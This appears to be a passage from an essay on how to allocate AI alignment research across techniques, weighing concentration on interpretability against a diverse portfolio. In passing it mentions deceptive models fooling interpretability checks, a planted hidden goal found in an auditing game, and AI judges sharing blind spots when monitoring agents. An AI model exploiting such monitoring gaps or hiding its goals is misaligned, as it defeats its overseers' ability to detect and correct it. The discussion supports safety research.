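The first condition for concentrating research on a keystone is that it has very wide coverage. In the example, if a successful keystone left a risk of 20% instead of 5%, putting all the effort into it would leave an average risk of 44%, which is higher than the risk even with fully coupled layers. A keystone that is only somewhat better than its rivals does not justify most of the field's effort.

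OscarD gives a reason to expect this kind of advantage with superintelligence. A government's hackers can get past any number of ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs, so one very secure layer would be worth more than all of them. He would also much prefer one strong argument that a superintelligence is aligned, with steps that are easy to check, to many weaker arguments. He adds that such arguments are hard to find, and that even a strong one may contain an unnoticed flaw.

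A high threshold is plausible for some techniques. ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, so one that works in most cases would fall short. Most of the benefit of Hubinger's plan also comes at the end. But Amodei expects each advance in interpretability to be useful, and the record so far supports him for modest uses such as repairing a test. The threshold probably applies to one particular use, ruling out deception. In Kitcher's model, concentration is better if that would take more researchers than the field has, but nobody knows how many it would take.

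How early researchers learn that a technique is failing depends on how they measure progress. They got early warning in ARC's game because one clear counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. They got less with sparse autoencoders because the technical measures that Google DeepMind's team relied on did not reveal how little the tool would help with practical tasks. A field can therefore make a concentrated bet safer by testing the technique early against simple alternatives on tasks that matter. But some failures give no warning, such as when a technique wrongly indicates that a deceptive model is honest and researchers conclude that the technique worked.

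A plan to switch techniques halfway through also depends on researchers being able to move, and Kitcher notes that the need to retrain makes it hard for scientists to change fields. A mathematician who has spent four years on ARC's problem may not be much use to a team that secures computer networks, so the plan needs people who already know the second kind of work. Keeping a few researchers on each of the other techniques would preserve that knowledge.

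Concentrating research also makes more sense when the alternatives are weak, either because they depend on the keystone or because they tend to fail in the same cases. Hubinger thought that other plans depend on transparency tools, but sandboxes and access limits work without them. Measurements of shared failures so far cover only checks on single actions by AI agents, where the failures of AI judges overlapped heavily and those of fixed rules did not. If the failures of alignment techniques overlap as those of AI judges do, the right-hand column of the table applies to them. The remedy might then be to look for a different kind of layer, which would take much less research than a keystone.

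Finally, people often cite a deadline as a reason to focus on one technique, but the theory supports this only in a narrow case. A deadline leaves no time to try techniques one after another, and Nelson's answer was to try several at once. Concentrating is better only if the full effort would reach the threshold before time runs out and half the effort would not. By Amodei's 2025 estimates, a thorough "MRI" for AI might arrive years after the systems it is meant to examine. Someone who accepts those dates can still argue for speeding up the tool, but has to show that extra researchers would bring it forward by years.

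### Has interpretability taken too much of the effort?

The best test case for concentration is interpretability, which had grown to perhaps hundreds of people by 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research programs, estimates that pragmatic interpretability alone occupied the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. The first number is a headcount that includes people who work on interpretability part-time. Critics who say interpretability took too much are referring to its share of all alignment research, which neither number measures.

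A technique can deserve the largest group of researchers and still have too many. Where the next researcher should go depends on how much they would add to each technique. In the example with methods of 60% and 20%, suppose that 90 of the 100 researchers already work on the better method. One more person there raises the chance of success by about 0.12 percentage points, while one more on the less promising method raises it by about 0.44 points, nearly four times as much.

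A researcher can therefore believe that interpretability is the most promising technique and still do more good by working on another. Kitcher separates believing in a theory from choosing to work on it, and thinks a scientist may sometimes have to take up an idea that seems worse because the community needs someone to work on it.

The critics have some good evidence. Smith and colleagues, who had worked on sparse autoencoders themselves, guessed that the field had invested too much in them. Ordinary probes did better in their comparison, and probes did not come out of the years of work on reverse-engineering. As Nanda pointed out to 80,000 Hours, they are much older than mechanistic interpretability.

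But the effort did produce results that older methods had not. In Anthropic's auditing game, one team used sparse autoencoders, and its member in New York found the planted goal before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Nanda also cites a project on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person. Researchers extracted concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not, then taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions. This is a small version of what ARC wanted, which was to get from a model knowledge that its overseers lack. Nanda said it was the only example he knew of and had taken a great deal of effort, and he thought chess was easier than most subjects.

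The evidence makes it likely that the field put too much effort into one tool for a year or two. It is much weaker on whether interpretability as a whole had too many people, because judging that requires knowing what those people would have achieved on other work.

Nanda does not want the field to cut its investment in interpretability heavily. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to think interpretability had a low chance of mattering enormously, and now thinks it has a high chance of mattering moderately. The uses he has in mind, such as monitoring models and explaining what went wrong after an incident, do not require understanding the model completely.

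His change of mind matters for allocation even if the expected value of the work is unchanged. A small chance of an enormous success can justify concentrating effort on one technique, particularly if there is a threshold to reach. A good chance of a moderate success is what people normally look for in one part of a portfolio, and it justifies steady funding until the next researcher would add more elsewhere.

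Google DeepMind's team recommends that "on the margin" more researchers who share its goals, in companies and in universities, take a pragmatic approach. This advice is about what the next researcher should choose, given how many people already work on each approach, and it is compatible with wanting some people to continue with reverse-engineering. It would eventually stop being good advice if most of the field followed it.

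### Specialized laboratories

A field can be diverse even if each laboratory concentrates on one approach. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for pragmatic work in the same week that a member of OpenAI's interpretability team defended the ambitious version. One reader welcomed the difference, as long as both companies kept publishing their results, because the field would learn more than if everyone followed the same approach.

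Specialization also helps when two kinds of work are hard to combine. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a group should commit either to understanding models or to improving measured results, because the second aim tends to crowd out the first. If that is right, a field that wants to spend half its effort on each should have some laboratories do one and some do the other, rather than ask every team to split its time.

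Kitcher's threshold leads to the same conclusion. Ten people in ten laboratories, each working alone on an unpopular technique, may achieve less than ten people in one place. ARC is a small group that has stayed with a problem few others work on.

This arrangement depends on the choices of a few employers. Laboratories often hire from the same pool and want results on the same timetable, so they may all end up with similar programs. A company can also cancel its part of the field's research, as OpenAI did when it disbanded the Superalignment team. If no other laboratory is doing the same kind of work, the field loses it.

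### If research labor becomes cheap

In these models, AI systems that can do alignment research would strengthen the case for spreading effort across techniques, because they would increase the number of researchers. In the example with methods of 60% and 20%, the best plan for 30 researchers is to put all of them on the better method. With 100, about a third should work on the other method, and with 1,000 the best split is almost even, at 518 to 482. More labor would also make thresholds easier to reach, because a field that could once staff only one large effort could then staff several.

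The argument assumes that the new researchers have different ideas. Many copies of one model may try similar ideas and overlook the same problems, just as AI judges tend to miss the same dangerous actions. A thousand copies might then accomplish far less than a thousand independent researchers. In that case, a laboratory would gain more from using different models, or giving each group a different starting point, than from running extra copies.

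In Anthropic's August 2026 study, automated alignment researchers were given ten target failures, all of a kind that public benchmarks already measure. On such problems, a laboratory can let the systems try many approaches and keep whatever improves the score, provided it tests the winners on fresh cases. This is close to Nelson's situation, with prototypes that take very little effort to build and a reliable test flight.

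ARC's problem is different, because people can't easily tell whether a proposed solution works. Adding automated researchers would produce more proposals, but progress would be limited by the number of people able to judge them. N in Kitcher's formula would then be the number of competent human judges, which may be small enough to favor concentration. A laboratory could reasonably use automated researchers to widen its work on measurable failures while moving its best people to one or two problems whose answers nobody yet knows how to check. If those people found a way to check the answers to one of these problems, automated researchers could work on it too.
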